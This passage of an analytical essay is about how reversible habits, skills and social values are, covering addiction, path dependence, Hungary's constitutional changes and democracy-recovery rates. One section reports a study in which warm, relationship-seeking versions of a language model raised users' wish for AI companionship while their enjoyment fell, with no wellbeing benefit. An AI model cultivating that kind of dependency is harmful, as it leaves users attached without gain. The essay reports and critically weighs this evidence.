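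The experiment gives clearer evidence on whether addicts follow a consistent plan, as Becker and Murphy suppose. In their model, a smoker who says he wants to quit but cannot is like a single person who says he wants to marry but cannot. He will do it once he finds a way that leaves him better off. Such a person has no reason to restrict his future choices. Yet when Allcott and colleagues offered a second random group an app that let them set daily limits on their use, 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept those limits to the end. On average, people gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the app. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day.

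Participants also predicted correctly that the payments would have a lasting effect, but they hardly changed their behaviour in the weeks before the payments began. Consistent planners would have started cutting down early, because a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. Evidently, people can foresee a habit and still not act on that knowledge. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31 per cent less, without problems of self-control, which habit makes worse. The estimate depends on the assumptions of their model, and the volunteers, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic, were not typical Americans. The economists repeat the finding in a 2026 brief for Brookings, an American research institute, and note that a court decision in March of that year held Meta and Google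 liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

### Wanting without liking

Many of the people who set limits on their phones presumably kept picking them up without much pleasure. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain how this can happen by distinguishing liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it. The two usually go together, but they rely on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, will not seek food, but they still show signs of pleasure when someone puts sugar on their tongues. In addiction, by contrast, repeated use makes people want the drug and reminders of it more, even as they enjoy the drug less.

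The separation of wanting from liking matters to the test because disappointment is one way people notice mistakes. A man who bets more and enjoys it less has evidence that betting more was a mistake. If wanting followed liking, that evidence would be enough to make him stop, but when the two separate, he can notice the mistake and still want to bet.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the same separation in people who talk to AI. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which the participant talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

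At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, those who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They showed no benefit to their emotional or social health. The effects were largest for a moderately warm version, and the typical commercial model of 2025 was not much cooler than that.

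For 23 per cent of the participants, liking fell while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency, but the figure is not an estimate of how many people became dependent. It covers all five versions, and a warm version produced the pattern in only about one more person in 23 than a cold one did. The difference was one more in 11 when people who discussed their feelings with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The measure of wanting was a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the last week, when a paid study was about to end. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, warmth probably caused some of the effect.

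The test depends most on what happened after the trial, and there is little data on that. On the last day, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Kirk and colleagues did not measure the month-long users again, so the wanting might have faded in a week or lasted a year. They did follow up a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session. After a month without further contact, the warmth of the version these people had used made no detectable difference to how much they wanted AI companionship. That result does not show whether twenty conversations had a lasting effect.

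A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025 has the same gap. It randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as much as the reverse. The final survey also came at the end of the four weeks rather than after a period without the chatbot.

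An episode in August 2025 gives some evidence of how people react to losing an AI they are attached to. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In April it had reversed an update to GPT-4o in about a day, but by August users' attachment had become an obstacle to replacing the model. The protesters were not a representative sample, and because they got the model back, the episode does not show how long they would have missed it.

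### Losing the skills needed to go back

A person who relies on AI may still want to manage without it but find that he can't. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills and their ability to function independently. They call the result "AI lock-in" and believe it is already emerging in individuals, societies and countries. They use the term more loosely than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do, because a lost skill can often be relearned. Their case rests on scenarios rather than measurements, so it doesn't establish how fast skills fade or how long they take to recover.

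A translator who lets an AI draft everything for five years may still value good translation as much as ever and notice that her own drafts have become clumsy. But she would need a year of practice to get back to her old standard, and her clients will not wait. In the formula for the chance of return, she would score well on noticing the change and wanting to reverse it, but badly on being able to. She may then stop wanting to recover the skill, because work she once enjoyed is now slow and embarrassing. If the colleagues who could have retrained her have also stopped practising, recovery would take even longer.

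### Signs that appear early

In the illustration, a gambler just past the threshold needs a one-month break and one at full strength needs seven months, so it helps to spot the habit early. Falling enjoyment is a sign only if use is steady or rising, because novelty wears off in most things, including friendships that go on to become closer, and someone who is merely bored with a game plays it less. The man in the betting shop could compare how much he looked forward to the last ten Fridays with how much he enjoyed them.

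A failed attempt to stop is stronger evidence, especially if the attempt was long. Becker and Murphy expect addicts to fail several times while they look for a method that suits them, and in the illustration a man who relapses after six months would have succeeded after seven. Failure after a long break in new surroundings is much more worrying than failure after a weekend. If the gambler deliberately skips a month before anything has gone wrong, while he still thinks he could stop at any time, he finds out whether he is right. If he is near the threshold, the month may be enough to end the habit.

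Other people can often see that someone is losing alternatives before he sees it himself. According to Heyman, addicts are more likely to quit if they are married, have more education, earn more and worry about what their families think. Someone who loses his marriage or job because of a habit therefore loses what most often helps people quit. If the gambler met most of his friends at the betting shop, he will spend his Fridays alone when he stops going. A person can check whether he is losing a skill by occasionally doing the work unaided, as the translator could have done with one job a month, and seeing whether it takes longer than it used to.

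## How past choices and institutions make a society's values hard to reverse

A society's values depend on its past choices, as a gambler's habit depends on his past bets, but much of the pressure to keep those values comes from other people. For example, parents send their children to the church school because the neighbours do, and a shopkeeper closes on Sundays because her customers stay at home. Laws, salaries and official posts can then keep a value in force after many people have begun to doubt it.

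### Drawing balls from an urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws one at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, and the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns, meaning that the more often people have chosen an option, the more likely or rewarding it is for the next person to choose it.

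The chance of two reds in the first two draws is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Every possible number of reds is also equally likely after any number of draws. A particular order of *n* draws that contains *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability of *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. Every final share of red is therefore equally likely at the start, and neither colour has an advantage.

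Red's share nevertheless settles, because each new ball counts for less. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds a hundred balls, no draw can move it by even one point. If 9 of the first 12 balls are red, there is a 95 per cent chance that red's long-run share will lie between 48 and 94 per cent. If 75 of the first 100 are red, that range narrows to between about 66 and 83 per cent. This is lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, except that it happens gradually and no single draw is responsible. The imbalance also becomes harder to undo, since restoring an even mix takes 6 extra blue balls in the urn of 12 and 50 in the urn of 100.

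In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) applied the same idea to markets in which buyers have their own tastes. Puffert gives a simple numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Before anyone has bought either technology, A is worth 10 to some buyers and B is worth 8. For the others, these values are reversed. Every ten purchases of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone, perhaps because more people can repair it. Once A leads by more than 20 purchases, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and everybody buys A from then on.

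If the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive at random, one technology gets that far ahead after 441 purchases on average, and nobody can predict which one. Unlike the urn, which can settle at any mixture, this market ends with a single winner. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. In the example, a buyer who prefers B needs a subsidy of about 1 to choose B when A leads by 30, and about 8 when A leads by 100.

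### The keyboard dispute

The economist Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. According to Puffert, the layout's designers arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But the first schools to teach eight-finger typing happened to use QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and this gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which David believed was much faster, never gained more than a small following.

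The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. David had repeated a claim, based on dubious experiments, that typists recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. The ergonomic studies they preferred found that Dvorak's advantage was at most 2 to 6 per cent, too little to make retraining pay. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers of other keyboards could have offered training with their machines, but did not show that any had. QWERTY may therefore have won by early chance, even if the world lost little by it.

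Five years later, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three claims that people often confuse, using the example of VHS's victory over Beta, a rival video format. If the two were equally good, early chance decided the outcome, but nobody was worse off. If Beta later proved better in ways nobody could have foreseen, buyers might regret choosing VHS, but they had not chosen badly. The outcome was an avoidable error only if people knew of a better and affordable alternative and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare, because anyone who sees a better alternative can profit by helping people switch. For example, the owner of a promising format can sell it below cost until it catches on.

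Puffert replies that the interesting cases usually involve imperfect foresight. David had already suggested in 1987 that a market may settle on one option before anyone knows how good the others are.

Drawing on this dispute, someone assessing a change of values can ask whether anyone already knows of a better, practical alternative. If so, people should choose it, and they need no theory of lock-in to see why. If not, the change may still be a mistake that nobody can see yet. Liebowitz and Margolis would call later regret about such a choice naive, since the choice was reasonable when people made it. But it can do harm for just as long as if it had been unreasonable. The assessor should therefore also ask how hard it would be to switch if someone found a better alternative in ten years, and who would gain enough to organise the switch.

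Someone who could profit by promoting a better alternative is harder to find for values than for video formats. Nobody owns religious tolerance or can sell it at a loss until it becomes popular, although churches and political parties do spend money recruiting people to unpopular creeds. Values are also harder to compare than keyboards, because a researcher can time typists but cannot rank two moralities without relying on some values. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concede that less is known outside markets. Their warning still applies, because the long survival of a value does not prove that people are trapped in it. People may have compared it with the alternatives and kept it.

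The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are stronger in politics than in markets. A party that wins power can rewrite the rules under which its rivals compete. Voters struggle to tell which policy caused which result, and they have no equivalent of falling profits to show them that an institution is failing. Politicians who face an election within four years also have little reason to make sacrifices now for a benefit that will arrive in twenty. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that institutions depend on what people expect of one another, and that the codes an organisation uses to communicate resemble long-lived machinery. Even if a new minister cancels a policy in an afternoon, retraining the officials who think in its terms takes years.

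### How institutions hold values in place

Institutions can preserve a value in at least five ways, and each leaves signs that an assessor can look for before the change.

| Means | How it works | What to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment thresholds | Repeal takes more votes than a normal government has | The votes that repeal needs, and how often elections give any party that many |
| Long appointments | Officials chosen by one government can obstruct the next | Which posts carry a veto, and when their terms end |
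| Control of schools and media | People hear little in favour of the alternative | Who appoints and pays editors and university heads, and whether critics can start rivals |
| Groups that live off the rule | People whose incomes depend on the rule defend it | How many jobs and budgets the rule would support, and how well its beneficiaries could organise |
| Loss of memory | Fewer people have lived under the old arrangement | How old its youngest adult witnesses will be at the deadline, and whether anyone elsewhere still lives that way |

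Thresholds and appointments mainly reduce people's ability to reverse a change. Schools, media and fading memory make them less likely to notice a mistake or want to correct it. People who earn money from a change contribute to both effects to some degree. In the town that licensed a casino, the croupiers would come to see their work as respectable and would campaign to keep it. Before voting, the council could count their jobs in the casino's application and work out that after thirty years nobody under 48 would have lived in the town as an adult before the casino opened.

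A threshold needs particular care. If only one party can ever win two thirds, a rule that requires two thirds both to adopt and to repeal a measure binds everyone else, even though it looks fair to all sides. Hungary's experience over sixteen years was a test of this.

### What an assessor could have estimated in 2012

Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and adopted its own constitution the next year. It also expanded the use of cardinal laws, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. Such laws had existed since the end of communism to force parties to compromise on matters such as courts and elections, and Fidesz extended them to pensions, migration and some taxes. Beáta Bakó, in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026), puts the number of cardinal laws at more than thirty, while *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian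 parliamentary elections* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, puts it at about sixty. Bakó writes that Fidesz expected a future government with a simple majority to be unable to change them.

Suppose an assessor in 2012 had defined return as another party winning, within fifteen years, the two-thirds majority needed to replace the constitution. Four elections were due in that time. If she had given Fidesz's rivals a one-in-four chance of winning each election, and a winning rival a one-in-four chance of reaching two thirds, the chance of return at each election would have been one in sixteen. Over four elections, that comes to 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23 per cent.

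The election rules were a reason for her estimate to be higher. Fidesz had abolished the second round of voting in single-member districts, so a candidate could win a seat with well under half the vote. It had also given winning candidates' parties extra votes towards their list seats. Both changes favour the largest party, whichever it is. An assessor who noticed this might have given a winning rival an even chance of reaching two thirds, which would have raised the fifteen-year figure to 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41 per cent.

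She would then have had to allow for Fidesz's growing control of the media. If the chance of a rival victory fell by five points at each election, from 25 per cent to 10, her estimate would drop to 31 per cent. With a five-year deadline, which covered only the 2014 election, it would be no more than about one in eight. These inputs are invented, and she would have done better to start from the rate at which other countries have recovered from autocratic turns. Still, the exercise suggests that a careful assessor would have issued a warning without calling reversal impossible.

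Fidesz then won two-thirds majorities in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In April 2026 Tisza won a two-thirds majority with 53 per cent of the vote, against 38.4 per cent for Fidesz. According to Bakó, Fidesz had not anticipated that it might stop being the strongest party, and the rules it had written for the strongest party now worked for Tisza. We cannot tell from one result which of the three estimates was best, because events with a 23 per cent chance happen fairly often.

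### What Tisza has undone

Tisza used the threshold at once. On 15 June parliament passed the sixteenth amendment to the constitution by 135 votes to 50. The amendment limited prime ministers to eight years and prepared the way for the state to dissolve the foundations through which Fidesz had moved universities and public assets out of direct state control. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026), it also removed the legal basis of the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up in 2023. The amendment's author said the office had existed only "to instill fear".

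The seventeenth amendment, which parliament adopted on 13 July, went further. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* describes how it returned taxation, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland to ordinary law. It also ended the president's term early and removed four of the fifteen constitutional judges, including the court's president. Finally, it abolished the budget veto held by the Budget Council, a body staffed by Fidesz appointees. A veto could have led to the dissolution of parliament, so the council had leverage over any government that lacked a two-thirds majority.

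Poland shows what might have happened if Tisza had won without a two-thirds majority. Donald Tusk's coalition defeated Poland's nationalist government in 2023 but had no constitutional majority. Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, describes how President Duda's vetoes blocked the coalition's plan to restore the rule of law, and says that Tusk was still working around presidential vetoes in 2026. The Hungarian president's term ran until 2029, so Tisza would have had to work with him, and it could not have changed any cardinal law without votes from another party.

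Tisza has also started changing schools and media, though more slowly. The new government replaced the management of the public broadcaster and suspended its news for several days, running an apology for years of propaganda instead. It plans to abolish the university foundations and stop placing state advertising with outlets close to Fidesz. New managers can change what a station broadcasts within a week, but the journalists and professors trained under the old managers will be working for decades.

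### What has not changed

The sixteenth amendment would originally have deleted a sentence that obliges every organ of the state to protect Hungary's constitutional identity and Christian culture. Fidesz's ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party, started a petition to save it. On 26 May, six days after Tisza members introduced the bill, Magyar changed it to keep the sentence. Uitz took this as a sign that the new government might not intend to undo the ideology of Orbán's constitution after all.

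Hungary's 2021 law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality to children was still in force after the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it in April. The constitution still recognises only two sexes, as TASS reported in December. The election rules that favour the largest party also remain in place, though Magyar wants to change them before the next general election.

The new constitution he has promised is at an early stage. Under a draft law of December 2026, the government would write the text with advice from a 40-member council. Fakti.bg reports that the governing party would appoint ten members and opposition parties in parliament six, with most of the rest coming from civil society, the legal profession and universities. Parliament expects to vote on the procedure in February 2027.

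### The case against the new amendments

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted the goal of restoring the rule of law but objected that the seventeenth amendment removed the president and the head of the Constitutional Court without due process. The constitution already provided for impeachment, conducted by the court, but the government amended it instead and gave the public five days to comment. Human Rights Watch compared the new age limit of 70 for constitutional judges to a 2011 Fidesz measure that forced judges out at 62. The EU's court found that measure unlawful in 2012.

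The amendment also bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again. That excludes 22 of Fidesz's 52 MPs, according to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* (2026). Critics say no other EU country has a comparable limit. The constitutional lawyer Péter Stánicz rejects the charge that the similar limit on prime ministers is retroactive. He told Telex it would be retroactive only if it stripped someone of an office already held.

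Fidesz asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the amendment. On 17 August the court declined because, under a restriction Fidesz itself had imposed in 2013, it may review only how parliament adopts an amendment, not its content. Magyar announced that the changes had proved constitutional, but Világgazdaság's *Döntött az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) points out that the court had not decided that. The jurist Péter Hack, in Infostart's *Ezért nem semmisíthette meg az Alkotmánybíróság az alaptörvény-módosítást* (2026), concludes that no Hungarian institution can now restrain a two-thirds majority that follows the correct procedure, and that only the European courts might.

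A delegation from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, was in Budapest at the end of October to gather information. Fidesz was awaiting the commission's opinion. In Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), Fidesz MP Balázs Hidvéghi called the amendments political revenge.

These objections concern reversibility as well as legality. Tisza has shown that a two-thirds majority can dismiss a president by amendment, so long terms now do little to protect officials, whether party loyalists or independent watchdogs, from the next such majority. That makes Tisza's own changes easy to undo. The ban on long-serving MPs makes them harder to undo, because it removes experienced politicians from the party most likely to try. Magyar's plan to stop each new two-thirds majority from amending the constitution would have a much larger effect. If he carries it out,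 an assessor should test his constitution for lock-in, as one should have tested Orbán's.

### Institutions or values?

Hungarians have regained the power to replace their constitution, but this does not show whether their values changed under Orbán or have changed back since. The election is weak evidence because Tisza is also a conservative party. PISM reports that it campaigned on corruption, failing public services, economic stagnation and rising prices. Bakó believes that voters also feared an open dictatorship, which would suggest that many had kept their democratic values throughout. But a voter who fully agreed with Orbán on family and nation could still have voted against him because of the state of the hospitals.

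A Publicus poll of August 2026 found that 61 per cent of Hungarians wanted a new constitution and 24 per cent wanted to keep the existing one, according to OBOZ.UA's *Мадяр хоче змінити конституцію Угорщини*. That finding is about the constitution as a whole, and many of the 61 per cent may want the new one to protect Christian culture too. Magyar's retreat over the sentence protecting it suggests that he thought the sentence was popular, or at least politically risky to attack. Fidesz may have made it popular, or may have written into law what most Hungarians already believed.

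Telling these apart would require answers to the same survey questions from before 2010 and after 2026, and an estimate of how opinion would have moved without Fidesz, perhaps based on neighbouring countries. Too little time had passed, at least, for the loss of memory to have an effect, since anyone over 34 at the 2026 election was already an adult when Fidesz took power in 2010. After fifty years of the same government, hardly anyone of working age would have been an adult when it took power.

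### Clauses that no majority can amend

Fidesz never raised the two-thirds threshold, so another party could reach it. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, puts some principles beyond the reach of any majority. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the division of the country into federal states and their part in making laws. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to legislate without it, by a vote that met the two-thirds requirement for constitutional change. Article 79(3) was written to prevent a two-thirds vote from doing that again.

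No number of votes can repeal the German clause, so it is harder to reverse than anything in Orbán's constitution. But it helps Germans reverse other decisions, because as long as the country remains a democracy, voters can remove a government they regret and repeal most of its laws. A clause that made one party's tax policy or religion unamendable would be just as hard to repeal without helping people reverse anything else. An assessor should therefore consider both the votes needed to repeal a rule and how the rule affects people's chances of correcting their other mistakes.

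An unamendable clause also depends on people to enforce it, and it cannot make them keep valuing what it protects. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bars parliament from abolishing democracy by amendment, and the Federal Constitutional Court can review the content of amendments, which Hungary's court has not been able to do since 2013. But Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects. Most German lawyers hold that parliament still cannot simply delete it, but judges would have to uphold that view. Article 146 also lets the German people replace the whole Basic Law with a constitution they freely adopt, and scholars disagree about whether the protected principles would bind them.

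## Estimating reversibility from past cases

Someone assessing in 2012 whether Hungary's autocratic turn would be reversed could have started by asking how many other countries had returned to democracy after a similar turn. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. The cases should be similar enough that their rate of reversal helps estimate the chance of reversal in a new case. The assessor chooses the class, counts the reversals, records how long each took, allows for cases that are still unresolved, and adjusts for how the new case differs from the rest.

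Suppose the town considering a casino finds 20 other towns that licensed one (the numbers are invented). Four closed theirs within five years. Of the 16 casinos that stayed open, six are only five years old, so nobody knows what those towns will do next. The other ten opened at least ten years ago, and three of them closed in their second five years.

Seven of the 20 towns closed their casinos, which is 35 per cent, but this rate is correct only if none of the six newer casinos closes in its second five years. Leaving those six out gives seven in 14, or 50 per cent. That is too high, because it excludes six towns that kept their casinos for five years but includes every town that closed one quickly.

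A survival curve avoids both errors by including each case for as long as it was observed. In the first five years, 16 of 20 casinos survived, or 80 per cent. In the next five, seven of the ten under observation survived, or 70 per cent. The chance of surviving both periods is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the chance of closure within ten years is 44 per cent. On a graph, the curve starts at 100 per cent and steps down whenever a case reverses. If it flattens, the cases that did not reverse early rarely reversed later. The method assumes that newer cases will behave like older ones, which would be wrong if the newer casinos had longer licences.

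The last step is to adjust the estimate for how this case differs from the past ones. Perhaps this town would rely on its casino for a third of its budget, as few of the other towns did, and the assessor thinks this halves the odds of closure. Odds of 44 to 56 become 22 to 56, a 28 per cent chance. The halving is a judgement, and writing it down lets other people dispute it.

### When no case has gone back

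Sometimes an assessor finds no reversals among *n* past cases. If each case independently had a chance *p* of reversing, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the largest value that would still produce this result at least one time in 20, so it satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. It is therefore about 10 per cent after 30 cases without a reversal and about 1 per cent after 300.

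The rule requires independent cases, and there are few in history. In 1988 Communist parties ruled eight countries in eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union, and none had ever lost power for good. With eight cases and no reversals, the exact bound on the chance of reversal is 31 per cent. Within four years all eight had lost their monopoly on power. Most of them had depended on the Soviet army, so they were closer to one case than to eight, and one case without a reversal is almost no evidence about the next.

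### How often countries recover from autocratic turns

Researchers have counted reversals most thoroughly for autocratic turns, which are changes in institutions and only partly in values. The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks experts to rate elections and freedoms in nearly every country, and combines their answers into an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used this index to find every fall of at least 0.10 in a country's score since 1900. They counted a fall as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 began within five years of the fall's end.

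Countries had reversed 98 of the 204 falls in democracy that had finished by the end of 2022, or 48 per cent. With another year of data, Nord (2025) counted 102 reversals in 198 episodes, or 52 per cent. There were fewer episodes despite the extra year, so V-Dem must have revised some older scores or decisions. In the version of the article published in 2025, the rate for the last thirty years is 73 per cent, and 90 per cent of the reversals restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. On average, the turnaround came about five years after the fall began.

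These figures leave out the 40 declines still under way at the end of 2022. Nord and colleagues counted 32 reversals among the 46 episodes that had finished since the mid-1990s, or 70 per cent. Including the 40 would make the rate 37 per cent (32 of 86) if none of them ended in recovery and 84 per cent if all of them did. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of the 40 might recover if the trend continues. But the unfinished episodes will probably recover less often than the finished ones did, for the same reason that leaving out the newer casinos gave too high a figure. India's decline, for example, began in 2008 but doesn't count against the 70 per cent because it hasn't ended.

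V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) lists 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025. One was Hungary, whose voters removed its government four months later, so it would also be wrong to assume that every unfinished case is permanent. Eleven countries left the list in 2025. V-Dem classes four of them as good news (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea). Another five had stopped declining but remained at a lower level, and two were close to the threshold for inclusion. Four in 11 is about 36 per cent, well below 73 per cent, though some of the five that stopped declining may still recover within the five years allowed.

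The five-year rule also excludes some returns to democracy. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and fell in 1983, but Nord and colleagues do not count this as a reversal because the country's recovery began six years after its decline ended. They also treat fascist Italy and Pinochet's Chile as durable autocracies, though both countries later became democracies. If returns within fifty years counted, the rate should therefore be higher than 52 per cent.

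As with the eastern European regimes, the number of cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 98 turnarounds took place in 65 countries, and Argentina alone had five of them between 1930 and 1974, as soldiers and civilians alternated in power. Several others were in European countries that Nazi Germany occupied and the Allies freed. Those cases are little help in judging an elected leader who is packing the courts, because no foreign army will remove him.

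### Why other researchers find that recovery rarely lasts

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, studied only countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back, and checked whether each held its recovered level of democracy for five years. Roughly four in five did before 1994, but nearly 90 per cent have failed to since then. The two successes since 1994, Malawi and Mali, both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

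Their figures are slightly inconsistent. They count 21 recoveries since 1994 but put the success rate at 10.5 per cent, which is two in 19. Five of the 21 recoveries finished in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Without those five, two of 16 succeeded, or 12.5 per cent. If all five lasted, the rate would be a third. AlterNet's *Still 'at risk'* repeats a count of 19 relapses in 21 countries, which treats the five undecided cases as failures.

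Both groups use V-Dem's index, and their results are compatible because they define success differently. A country might fall from 0.70 to 0.40, climb back to 0.68, and then slip to 0.62 over the next four years. Nord and colleagues would count this as a full recovery because 0.68 is within 0.10 of the starting score, and they would consider the later drop of 0.06 too small to record as a decline. Bianchi and colleagues would count the same case as a failure because they treat any later drop of more than 0.05 as a relapse.

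Nord and colleagues' name for their reversals, "democratic turnarounds," is also confusing, because "democratic" here means only that the country moved up the scale. Bianchi and colleagues point out that in more than half of the 68 turnarounds that ended near their starting level, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end.

Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, are stricter still. They study gradual erosion under elected governments, which they define as a decline lasting at least five years with no sudden drop as large as a coup causes. They use a broader V-Dem index, which also covers things such as the rule of law, and they require a country to regain its full original score. Of the 25 countries with such erosion since 1990, four regained their original score: Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka. Only Sri Lanka had held it for five years. Six others began to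 recover and then declined again, six were partway back, and nine were still declining.

| Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic turns in the last thirty years (published version of the Nord article) | A substantial rise begins within five years | 73% |
| Autocratic turns since 1900 (Nord) | The same | 52% |
| Turns that began in a democracy, last thirty years (Nord and Lindberg (2025)) | Democracy breaks down and then returns | 42% |
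| Gradual erosion since 1990 (Somer and McCoy) | The country regains its full original score | 16% |
| Countries that had already recovered, since 1994 (Bianchi and colleagues) | The recovered level holds for five years | 12.5% |

The last row covers only countries that had already recovered, so it measures something different from the other rows. To estimate the chance of a recovery that lasts, an assessor could multiply the rates in the first and last rows (0.73 × 0.125), which gives about 9 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of countries, but it shows that the same index over the same three decades can give a chance of return of either 9 or 73 per cent, depending on whether the recovery has to last.

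Which figure to use depends on how she has defined return. If a people need only one free election to get rid of a policy they regret, the higher figure fits better. If the harm comes from living for decades without secure rights, a recovery that collapses after three years does little to reduce it, and the lower figure fits better. Neither figure is evidence that autocratic turns usually cause lock-in. Lock-in would require most countries to settle, but countries that keep recovering and relapsing are unstable, a pattern Bianchi and colleagues describe as volatility.

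Individual cases help to show what is missing from the numbers. Nord and colleagues open their paper with Zambia, where the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema defeated an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. Bianchi and colleagues use Zambia as a warning, because Hichilema's government decriminalised criticism of the president but then obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. They also use Sri Lanka as a warning, though it is the only recovery that Somer and McCoy count as lasting. The president who won there in 2015 promised to limit his own powers, but in 2018 he tried to replace the prime minister with the strongman he had defeated.

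Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail. Appointees of the old government obstruct the new one, the new leaders find the powers they inherited useful, and foreign governments put less pressure on them than they did in the 1990s. An assessor can look for the first two in her own case and adjust for them. Nord and Lindberg add that strong courts and long experience of democracy make a breakdown less likely once a decline has begun, while legislatures can do little to stop it.

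### East Germans and the state

A country can regain free elections in a year, but its people may take much longer to change their views on what a government is for. Germany offers an unusually good test, because Communists ruled the East for about forty years while the West had a market economy. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans' answers to a large household survey in 1997 and 2002, which asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who are old, sick or out of work. East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the economists allowed for differences in income. The gap was widest among older people, who in the East had lived under Communism longest.

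The gap narrowed between the two surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated from the pace that it would close in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones replacing them, and the rest to people changing their views. The distinction matters for estimating reversibility because replacement can return a society to its earlier values even if nobody who lived through the change goes back, but only if the young don't learn the new values from their parents and teachers.

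Two surveys five years apart are a weak basis for a 40-year forecast, since the people who find it easiest to change their minds probably do so first. When Mariia Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied the question again three decades after reunification, they found that East Germans still wanted a stronger state. This makes the lower end of the original estimate look too optimistic, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because the upper end lies in the 2030s or later.

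Using West Germans as the standard is also a problem. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann argued in 2020 that the two parts of the country had differed before Communism. The east had a larger working class and lower church attendance. Around three million people then left for the west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control had the most reason to go. If East Germans would have favoured a larger state anyway, part of the gap is not an effect of Communism, and that part might never close, even after Communism's effects had worn off. The same problem arose with the town's views on gambling.

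### Six centuries of antisemitism

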